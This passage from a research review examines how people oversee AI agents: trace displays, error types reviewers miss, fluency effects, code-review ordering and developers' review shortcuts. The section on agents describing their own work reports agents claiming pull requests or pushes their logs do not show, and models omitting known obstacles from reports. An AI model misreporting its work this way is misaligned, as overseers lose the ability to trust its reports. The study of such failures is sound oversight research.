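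Readers may also tend to notice the consequences of a mistake before its origin. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person with a software engineering background labelled 40 runs without knowing which had succeeded. They avoided flagging successful runs, but most of the steps they blamed were ones where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or didn't change. One reader is very little evidence about people in general, but the result shows that someone can be good at avoiding false alarms and still poor at finding where a run went wrong.

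Some other projects report much higher agreement, but their methods make the figures hard to compare. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a language model drafted the labels for each coding run before two people reviewed them. The reviewers' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Both started from the same draft, so they could agree by accepting the same mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on the critical step in one set of runs, after excluding every run on which no two of its three readers agreed.

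These projects use such drafts because traces can be long. The failed search runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. Its annotators therefore received a model's suggestions about where to look, which they could correct or discard. A suggested error region is a powerful change to the display that could improve detection or narrow the reviewer's search too soon. None of these projects randomly assigned readers to work with or without the suggestions, so their agreement figures can't show which happened.

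If skilled readers disagree about which step was faulty, reviewers in experiments on trace displays may score poorly at locating errors because the answer key is arbitrary. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using planted errors, or natural errors with an obvious origin, such as a skipped page. For failures with a less clear origin, they could accept any step in an agreed range and separately measure whether the reviewer described the mistake correctly.

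### Watching the plan and the browser together

In all the studies of finished traces, people could go back and reread. Someone watching an agent live has to follow it at the agent's pace. Many agent products also show a written plan in one panel and the browser in another.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this arrangement on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or costs hidden until late in a purchase. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching a recording with the agent's text beside its actions. They could pause the recording or skip a task to show that they disagreed.

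Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Some relied on the written plan alone. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming that a product was the cheapest. Because the text was separate from the browser, people had to match the two themselves while the screen kept changing. Wickens and Carswell's advice to place related information together would predict this kind of difficulty.

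People supervising the agent still avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. With preselected settings, for instance, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But Tang and colleagues found that participants often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and not because they recognised the manipulation. Every task contained a manipulation, so stopping never counted as a false alarm. Operator also avoided some manipulations on its own.

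Participants said they hadn't noticed a manipulative design in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when they did the task themselves. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected, not the others on the page.

The experiment didn't include a single-panel display, so it can't show how much of this came from the split screen and how much from watching somebody else's work. A direct test could place a short explanation next to each action in the browser and slow or pause the recording when the page changes. It would also need harmless websites, to check whether supervisors had become better at recognising manipulation or just quicker to stop.

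Changing when people supervise an agent may matter at least as much as changing what they see. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people and found that the oversight strategy affected how often they encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. A strategy can therefore reduce the number of mistakes that reach reviewers and still leave them poorly equipped to correct the rest.

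## Why does a well-ordered trace look right when it is wrong?

Some people in the Magentic-UI studies approved wrong results because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A faulty record can seem reasonable because a missing step leaves no visible gap, or because the agent wrote the record in its own favour. Readers may also mistake readable, long or confident text for correct text. These explanations have different implications for whether plain prose would protect reviewers better than a step list, but those implications are inferences because the underlying experiments didn't compare a paragraph with a list of the same content.

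### A missing step leaves no mark

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice different kinds of error in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales.

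A model wrote sound reasoning for each situation, and the researchers edited some of it so that it left out a critical step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Two people checked the edits and found the intended error in 95.8% of cases.

| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d′ | Mean agreement | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
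| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values follow from the published percentages and measure how well people told flawed reasoning from sound. All three use the same false-alarm rate, so they differ because some errors seemed more suspicious than others, not because people lowered their threshold for some of them. If half the reasoning were flawed and people used the best possible threshold, a d′ of 0.75 would give about 65% correct verdicts, compared with 77% for contradictions and 50% for guessing. Each person judged only one item, so these values describe the whole group, and combining people with different thresholds usually gives a lower d′ than a typical individual's.

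Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing the two statements that clash, and they can check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues also point out that people may have considered some missing steps too obvious to need stating. The wording of the question may have lowered the figure further, because someone who noticed a gap could reasonably have said that it wasn't a factual or logical error.

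The researchers varied the question only for AI models, which judged the same kind of reasoning as people did. With a generic question, the models caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. When the prompt described the possible kinds of error, they caught 79% with the same share of false alarms, which raises d′ from about 0.35 to 1.65. A prompt that targeted omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50% and d′ fell to about 1.28. Describing the kinds of error helped the models tell flawed reasoning from sound, while targeting omissions alone mostly made them more likely to flag any reasoning.

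In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found the same weakness with a diagram. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed some major branches, people raised their estimates for "all other problems" by far too little, and so did experienced mechanics. They took the well-organised tree to be nearly complete.

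If a missing step is the problem, prose and a step list should do equally badly when both leave out the same thing, as both did with the second page of invoices. Numbering the steps might be slightly worse, since an unbroken sequence from 1 to 3 looks complete, but no experiment has tested this. Structure should help only if it includes a place for the missing fact. A form with the field "pages retrieved: __ of __" would show the omission as a blank or a mismatch.

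Omissions were the kind of error that people found hardest to notice, and reviewers would also encounter them often. When Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models, omissions were the most common type of error in all six. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model classified the errors and two people checked only a subset.

### The conclusion already seems right

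Participants in Park and colleagues' study may have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed with its verdict. Agreement with the verdict was closely correlated with trust in the system (r = 0.82), and people who agreed more were somewhat less likely to flag an error (r = −0.29). One explanation is that people who like a conclusion don't look hard at the argument for it. That would resemble the "reasonable process" approvals in the agent studies, except that people would be excusing the process because the answer seemed plausible, rather than excusing the answer because the process seemed reasonable.

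Finding an error could instead have lowered people's agreement, since everyone answered the question about errors first. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention.

Participants who missed an error gave mean ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for sound reasoning. Those who flagged an error gave lower mean ratings, 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

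For omissions, 27.5% of participants both missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, about twice the share for the other errors. Most of that difference arose because participants missed omissions more often, not because a missing step made the reasoning especially convincing. Among those who missed the error, the share who gave such a rating was similar for omissions (45%), contradictions (47%) and invented details (39%).

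People also missed the model's mistakes without having much trust in it. Even for sound reasoning, mean trust was 3.23, below the midpoint of the scale. Telling reviewers to be sceptical of AI may therefore not make them more vigilant, because they may already be sceptical and still not know where to look.

Moral judgements about pictures are an unusual test, because readers often have an opinion before they see the reasoning and no external fact settles the matter. Someone checking an invoice total may have no opinion about the answer beforehand. If readers do judge the reasoning by its conclusion, the layout of the steps should make little difference, because the conclusion is the same in prose or in a list.

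### The agent describes its own work

A trace can also look orderly because the agent that wrote much of it left out the disorder. The closing reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned few of the agents' actions. Short reports aren't necessarily misleading, so the researchers also compared the agents' accounts with their plans to see whether the accounts were biased.

In 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The true figure may be lower, because a language model extracted the plans, and a hand check found that about a fifth of the extracted steps weren't stated in the text. Developers were just as likely to change the agent's code later when the agent had kept to its plan as when it hadn't (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35), so abandoning a plan was no sign of bad work. A display that marked every abandoned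 step as a warning would therefore raise many false alarms.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then asked whether the closing report was closer to the plan or to the log. They reduced the report (R), the plan (P) and the log (L) to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Their index is

Rep = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|

Here LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of actions in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. The report shares three actions with the plan and two with the log, so the index is (3 − 2) / 3, or about 0.33. A positive value means the report fits the plan better than what the agent did.

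The index had a median of exactly zero over 2,327 sessions, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But it rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent abandons it.

This conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because part of the correlation follows from how the index is defined. If the log contains every planned step in order, then anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index can't be above zero. The more steps an agent abandons, the higher the index can go. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this effect. They could test for it by randomly swapping reports between sessions and checking whether the real reports produce a stronger correlation than the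 swapped ones.

Individual cases give more direct evidence of misleading reports. One agent reported "Created PR #117" (a request to merge its changes into the project), but its log contained only commands that inspected existing work. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no push. Such claims look right in a list of steps because a reader would expect the last step to be something like "Created PR".

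Having another model check these claims may not solve the problem. A person judged 63 of 99 sampled claims to be unsupported by the log, and a language model with access to the same log accepted 37 of those 63. An automatic checker could therefore put a tick beside an unsupported claim. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of verdict, so it doesn't show how common unsupported claims are. They reported that the model's verdicts were too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

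Newer models don't necessarily write more complete reports. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Otherwise, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company described these as "known obstacles", which implies that the models had the information and left it out. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

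The tests measured what the models wrote, not what readers noticed, but someone who reads only the report has little chance of noticing an obstacle it omits. Unlike the invoice agent's missing page request, an attempt to open a missing file normally leaves an error in the log. A display built from the log could show that error even if the agent's report omitted it.

If traces mislead because the agent writes them, a paragraph and a step list by the same agent should mislead readers about equally, and a plainer record copied from the log should mislead them less. A list that reuses the agent's plan could mislead them most, because the agent writes the labels before doing any of the work and later adds only ticks. In a prose report, the agent at least has to write something after doing the work, although the cases above show that what it writes can still be false.

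### Ease of reading can pass for truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often. Repetition has a similar effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found in 1977 that people rated statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them in an earlier session.

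The sentences in an agent trace are usually clear and grammatical, and the same claim can appear in the plan, in a step label and in the closing report. A reviewer who reads three times that the agent has retrieved the March invoices may start to feel that this is an established fact, although all three statements come from the same source. This extends the findings of the psychology experiments, which used isolated statements that participants could not check. A reviewer who can open the tool output has better evidence than how familiar or easy to read the claim is.

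*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from research with language models. Evaluators rated answers from several anonymous models over three rounds. They often mixed up separate criteria, such as whether an answer was correct, relevant or grounded in sources. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and let wrong but well-formed answers pass. But the researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so harder material, the new forms or tiredness could explain the result. They also didn't compare polished and unpolished versions of the same answer, which would test the effect of fluency directly.

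If easy reading makes people careless, making a text harder to read might make them think. A 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues seemed to show this. Forty students answered three trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Of the students who read the questions in normal print, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, faint print.

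The result didn't hold up. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original data with data from 16 replication attempts and found that hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers. Reber and Schwarz measured something different, so their finding that ease increases belief may still be right. But designers shouldn't expect reviewers to catch more errors just because a trace is unpleasant to read. The advantage of a raw log is that it includes details a summary leaves out, such as "page 1 of 2".

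The experiments on reasoning displays also suggest that making a display easier to use can either help or hurt people's ability to catch errors. Coloured highlights made Nguyen and colleagues' participants faster and more willing to accept wrong answers, as expected if fluency increases trust. Zhou and colleagues' graph helped people find more errors without taking longer. A likely reason is that the graph made quantities easier to compare, while the highlights mainly made the model's own argument easier to follow. A single rating of a display's clarity won't distinguish how easy it is to read from how easy it is to check.

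The format that people find easier to read should gain more unearned belief, and whether that is prose or a list depends on the content. Three steps are easy to read in a paragraph, and an agent's smooth account of them may persuade as much as a tidy list. For a run of fifty-nine tool calls, a list would probably be more persuasive, because a single paragraph covering them all would be exhausting to read.

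### Reasons that explain nothing

An explanation can also reassure people without containing any information. In an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978, someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Researchers call such reasons "placebic".

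The empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger. For 20 pages, 24% of people agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty one, and 42% when given the real one. People seem to have considered what the reason meant once agreeing would take more of their time.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software by giving 30 people a prototype app that recommended food, with real explanations, placebic explanations or none. Placebic explanations produced similar levels of trust to real ones. But with only 30 people split across three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured how people felt about the app, not whether they accepted bad recommendations.

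Agent traces contain many nearly placebic sentences. "Searching for the invoices in order to find the relevant invoices" looks like a reason for an action but gives the reviewer nothing to check. A display with a field for the reason behind each step could encourage such sentences, because the agent has to fill the field even when there is nothing to explain. Prose has a small advantage here because it doesn't require a reason for every action. But an agent can fill a paragraph with empty reasons just as easily, and the word "because" may persuade reviewers in either format.

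The photocopier result also suggests that empty reasons would do the most damage in routine reviews, where each decision seems minor. Nobody has tested this with agents.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants saw the model's explanations but not its confidence level. They overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

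A colleague who writes a page about how they checked a figure has probably spent more time on it than one who writes a line, so length is a sensible clue to how much work they did. Length loses most of its value as a clue when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can easily produce a page whether or not it checked anything.

The mere presence of reasons can have a similar effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI performed no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

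Longer explanations tend to raise confidence, but they may not always cause people to miss more errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing participants the full reasoning made little difference to how many wrong answers they rejected.

The implications for layout depend on how readers judge length. If they respond to the number of words, prose should be more persuasive than a list of the same facts, because it needs linking phrases such as "after that, I". If they respond to how much work seems to have gone into the answer, a list should be more persuasive, because its steps are easy to count. A collapsed card labelled "59 steps completed" might then reassure people more than any paragraph, even though they haven't read any of the steps. An experimenter could separate the two effects by splitting the same text into different numbers of list items.

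### Confident wording leaves trust unchanged

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning in their moral-judgement experiment, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "definitely" or "it is evident that" to others. People flagged an error in 50.4% of cases with the cautious wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with the confident wording, a statistically significant effect. Mean trust was 2.70 with both the original and the confident wording and 2.56 with the cautious wording, but this difference was not significant. A company that monitored only its reviewers' trust ratings would have missed the drop in flagging.

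Park and colleagues describe this as confident wording suppressing error detection, but part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. The three rates average 46%, which is close to the average for all four versions of the reasoning (47.6%) and well below the average for the three flawed versions (58.2%), so they appear to include cases in which people flagged sound reasoning. If so, confident wording may have made people more reluctant to flag anything instead of less able to recognise an error. The researchers do report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that people missed more real errors too.

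One possible explanation is that step labels are usually too short to express doubt. An agent can write "I retrieved what appear to be all the March invoices" in a paragraph, but in a list this tends to become "Retrieved March invoices", and a tick makes it seem even more certain. This may be the clearest advantage of prose, though a designer could also preserve the doubt in a list by adding a confidence mark to each step.

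Prose also has the advantage only if agents express doubt when they should. Park and colleagues found more words expressing certainty than doubt in the model outputs they sampled. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of explanations matched the model's actual confidence. If an agent writes "appears to" in every sentence, the reviewer can't use the wording to tell which steps to check.

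## What does code review show about order, length and passing checks?

In code review, programmers routinely read one another's changes before a project accepts them. This resembles checking a trace, because the reviewer has to find the one faulty item in a long, ordered record that is mostly fine. Researchers can plant a bug in a known place and count it as found only if the reviewer's comment describes it, so code review experiments usually measure localisation as well as detection. An important difference is that a trace is an account of the work and may leave things out, whereas code reviewers read the work itself.

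### Position in the list

Popular review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers review them in that order. In slides on earlier research, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order affects which bugs people find. The 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short files without being told that it contained two bugs. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. The other, a missing "break" command, gave UK customers the wrong shipping cost. About half of the participants had the discount bug in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, and the rest had the reverse. The researchers renamed the files so that both orders were alphabetical.

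| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The code was the same in both orders, which makes this a cleaner test of layout than most comparisons of trace displays. The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it came last. The difference for the shipping bug was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the results for the two bugs can also be combined. Thirty-four people found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last, a gap that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.015 on an exact sign test).

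Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Their attention may have faded, or they may have decided they had done enough, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Roughly three quarters of participants didn't notice the effect, saying that a bug's position had made no difference to whether they found it.

The effect of file order on how many bugs get through in real projects is less certain. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are requests to merge changes into a project. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it. The share of such files rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in position 30, and the correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.02.

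Even this small rise may not come from the order, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. The measure is also crude, because it labels more than half of all files as having a missed bug, and the later fix may have nothing to do with the earlier review. This noise could hide a real effect, so the result doesn't contradict the experiment, but it gives little support for a large effect in practice.

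Changing the order can also shift reviewers' attention without increasing it. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues studied reviewers who read the changed tests before the changed program. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, these reviewers found as many bugs in the program as other reviewers did and more bugs in the tests, but fewer problems that would make the program hard to maintain.

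An agent's steps have a natural order, but designers still choose what a reviewer sees first. Several people in the Magentic-UI studies looked mainly at the final answer, regardless of where the error was. If reviewers pay less attention further down a trace, as they seem to with a list of files, they are more likely to miss a mistake in the fiftieth tool call than the same mistake in the first. An experiment could test this by placing the same error at different points in otherwise identical traces.

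### Longer changes and scattered evidence

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 software developers, nearly all professionals, to review one small code change and two roughly ten times as large. On average, participants found 59% of the bugs in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

The changes contained different bugs, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers found one type of bug, in which the programmer had passed two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers (76%) found a bug of this type. One of the large changes had two such bugs. Of the 25 reviewers who saw it as their first large change, 36% found one and 32% found the other.

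Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could have contributed. But the 25 people who saw the same large change last found its two bugs 40% and 32% of the time, about as often as those who saw it second. Reviewing speed is a more likely explanation. Participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change, 30 on the first large one and 21 on the second, which meant much less time per line on the large changes. Baum and colleagues point out that reviewers may have been overloaded or less motivated, and the experiment doesn't show which.

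Real projects show a similar drop in attention. Rahman and colleagues found that with each extra file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from two files to ten would roughly halve the odds. But comments are only a rough sign of attention, because a reviewer can read a file carefully without commenting on it.

A trace's length depends mostly on its content. A paragraph and a step list that each describe 59 tool calls in full will both be long, so choosing one over the other won't fix the length.

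Baum and colleagues also tested layout more directly by placing related parts of the large changes next to each other in some versions and scattering them in others. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 bugs an hour with the grouped orders, which were expected to work better, and 7.0 with the scattered ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and the means were closer, at 9.9 and 9.1. Twenty-six people rated the scattered order as more complicated, while 13 rated the grouped order as more complicated. The experiment fell short of its planned minimum of 60 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

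The distance between pieces of evidence may matter more for some bugs than for others. Forty-five participants also took a test of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the bugs that required combining separate parts of the code (Kendall's τ = 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Scores had almost no relation to how many bugs participants found when the bug was visible in one place (τ = −0.01).

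The invoice agent's mistake is scattered. The correlation suggests that people differ in how well they spot scattered mistakes, though it is modest. Wickens and Carswell's principle predicts that moving the pieces closer together would help, but the working-memory test doesn't show that it would.

### Telling reviewers what kind of mistake to expect

Many code review tools let reviewers see each other's earlier comments. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) suspected that a comment about one bug would lead people to look for similar bugs and overlook different ones. They gave 85 developers a code change with three bugs, two of the same type. Some participants saw a comment pointing out one of those two, and the rest saw no comments.

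The change had two versions. In one, the comment was about a missing value that could crash the program, in a place where reviewers don't usually check for one. In the other, it was about an unusual input (a corner case) that the program handled wrongly.

| Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: missing value, like the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
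| Version 1: a different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Version 2: corner case, like the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Version 2: a different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, but it was very large. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of problems they would otherwise forget, without distracting them from other problems. The evidence that comments work as reminders is good, but the evidence that they don't distract is weaker, because reviewers who saw a comment found fewer bugs of the other type in both versions, and the groups were too small to rule out a real loss.

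This benefit comes from the comment's content, not its layout. It is consistent with Park and colleagues' results with prompts that described the possible kinds of error.

Checklists give similar guidance before the review starts. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested whether such strategies help developers review code. Horizons magazine, reporting on the research, wrote that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. Efficiency in code review usually means bugs found per hour, so it can rise because reviewers find more bugs or because they finish sooner.

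Some participants in Spadini and colleagues' experiment said they missed a bug because they had seen tests alongside the code and assumed the tests covered the corner cases.

### Bugs behind a passing check

Dissanayake and colleagues studied this problem by having 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the code directly. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the requirements. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could move on. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality.

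The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had an obvious bug, which made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a hidden bug, and the checks passed. In one of these, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the bug by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total was zero.

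Participants fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers used messages, test runs and recordings to work out what happened in the other 43.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the bug | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the bug but didn't recognise it | 5 |
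| Recognised the bug but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the bug | 28 |

Very few people relied on the passing check alone. In most of the failures, they checked further, but in ways that could not have revealed the bug, such as asking the agent to "check the code" without identifying anything that might be wrong. One participant ran the tests and the required check, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test a requirement about upper and lower case, tested that requirement, and found the bug.

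People noticed something wrong slightly more often than the 39% figure suggests, since it counts only bugs they fixed. Fixing a bug also takes skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden bugs, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The experiment doesn't establish that the passing check caused people to miss the bugs, because every hidden bug came with a pass and no group saw the same bug without a check. People might have missed the bugs just as often if they had only read the code. The study also used a single interface, so it couldn't compare how reassuring a green tick, a sentence and a line in a log would be.

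The mix of tasks also made a pass unusually weak evidence that the code was correct. A pass lowered the chance of a bug in the agent's first attempt only from 67% to 50%. Participants didn't know these proportions, and in ordinary work passing a good set of tests would usually justify more confidence. The code also had to pass before participants could move on, which may have encouraged them to treat a pass as a sign that they were finished.

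### Feeling careful, looking careful and finding the bug

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and confident people say they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as running an example or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight means they found and fixed the bug.

Reviewers stayed confident even when they missed the bug. They did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of 71 tasks but still missed most of the bugs. A company that logged whether its reviewers had opened a file or run a test would therefore record oversight in nearly every case.

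Participants who fixed the bug spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it. Neither gaze, recorded with smart glasses, nor heart rate, recorded with a watch, reliably distinguished the two groups. So a display that prompts more on-screen activity, such as clicks, may not produce a better review.

The improvement after participants saw their first three results supports the same conclusion. They did extra checking about as often as before, in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but they recognised the bug in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their checks also seemed better targeted, with the share that addressed a risk specific to the task rising from 50% to 63%, although that change was not significant after allowing for differences between tasks.

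### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people, several of whom said that an obvious failure made them pay attention again. In the experiment, this alertness may have faded quickly. Participants fixed a hidden bug in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

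The contrast remained significant after allowing for the difficulty of each task. But the 9% comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The published figures also differ slightly. The paper elsewhere gives a 40% success rate for all hidden bugs that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13 successes. One more success in the smaller group would double the 9% to 18%.

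Fading alertness also does not easily explain why the rate fell as low as 9%. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden bugs that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the failure had made them more alert and the effect had then worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%. A fall to 9% would mean that one correct task left them less watchful than at the start. That is possible, but the six people may also have been weaker reviewers than the rest.

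Half of the cases counted as "before" a failure came from the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. The similar overall rates before and after a failure (39% and 40%) are therefore weak evidence that failures have no lasting effect. A better test would give many more people the same hidden bug after zero, one, two or five successes.

If the short-lived effect is real, a red mark in a trace where nearly every step has a green tick might make a reviewer look harder at the next step, but a run of successful steps might then undo the benefit. This is an extrapolation, since participants moved between whole programming tasks that took several minutes each, not between lines in a trace.

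### Plans, tests and summaries in place of the code

Developers who use agents at work describe similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The participants did most of their oversight before or after a run, when they set limits, planned the work with the agent or reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning.

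Developers put so much effort into the plan partly because they find the finished code hard to review. They didn't write it, there is a lot of it, and they may have to read it all again whenever the agent fixes something. Some still review it, including one developer who reads and approves every line because colleagues rely on them to know exactly how the code works.

Others read the plan instead of checking what the agent did. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what the agent did in between. This is risky if agents often depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found they did in a larger set of sessions.

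Test results are another substitute for reading code. One developer said they were easier to review than code, and asked the agent to run the tests and show the results. This can work well if the tests are good. Another developer was willing to ignore the code completely if people took full responsibility for making the tests match the product's needs. Relying on test results is less safe when the agent writes the tests, because if it misunderstood a requirement, it can repeat the mistake in them. It is even less safe if the developer sees only the agent's statement that the tests passed.

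Many developers also skim. One compares the agent's stated reasons with its actions as it works, then reads its summary of the changes. Another asks the agent to diagram how data moves through a large pull request, to check that the main parts are there and connected. Cognitive fit theory supports using a diagram here, since the question is about relationships. But the agent draws the diagram from its reading of the code, so a connection it has misunderstood may look correct.

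Developers tend to trust the agent most on subjects they know least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident if the answers agree, but agreement helps only to the extent that the agents don't make the same mistakes.

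Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as practical adaptations to having too much to check, not as laziness. The interviews show that some skilled users have these habits, but not how common the habits are or how many bugs they let through. Participants mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer runs produce more to read, which would probably make skimming more tempting.

### Reading the plan and ignoring the log

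In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) report that people lost interest during a run. Four software engineers at a company in the Philippines used Cline, an open-source coding agent, to write a program that copied data between Excel files. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years.

All four engineers worked actively on the task at the start, and three read the agent's plan closely. When the agent began writing code and running tools, text filled the screen, which the researchers call an "information dump". Two engineers looked away, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that". At the end, the engineers mainly checked whether the Excel file was right. This check helped one of them, who noticed that the output was inconsistent and gave the agent clearer instructions until it was correct.

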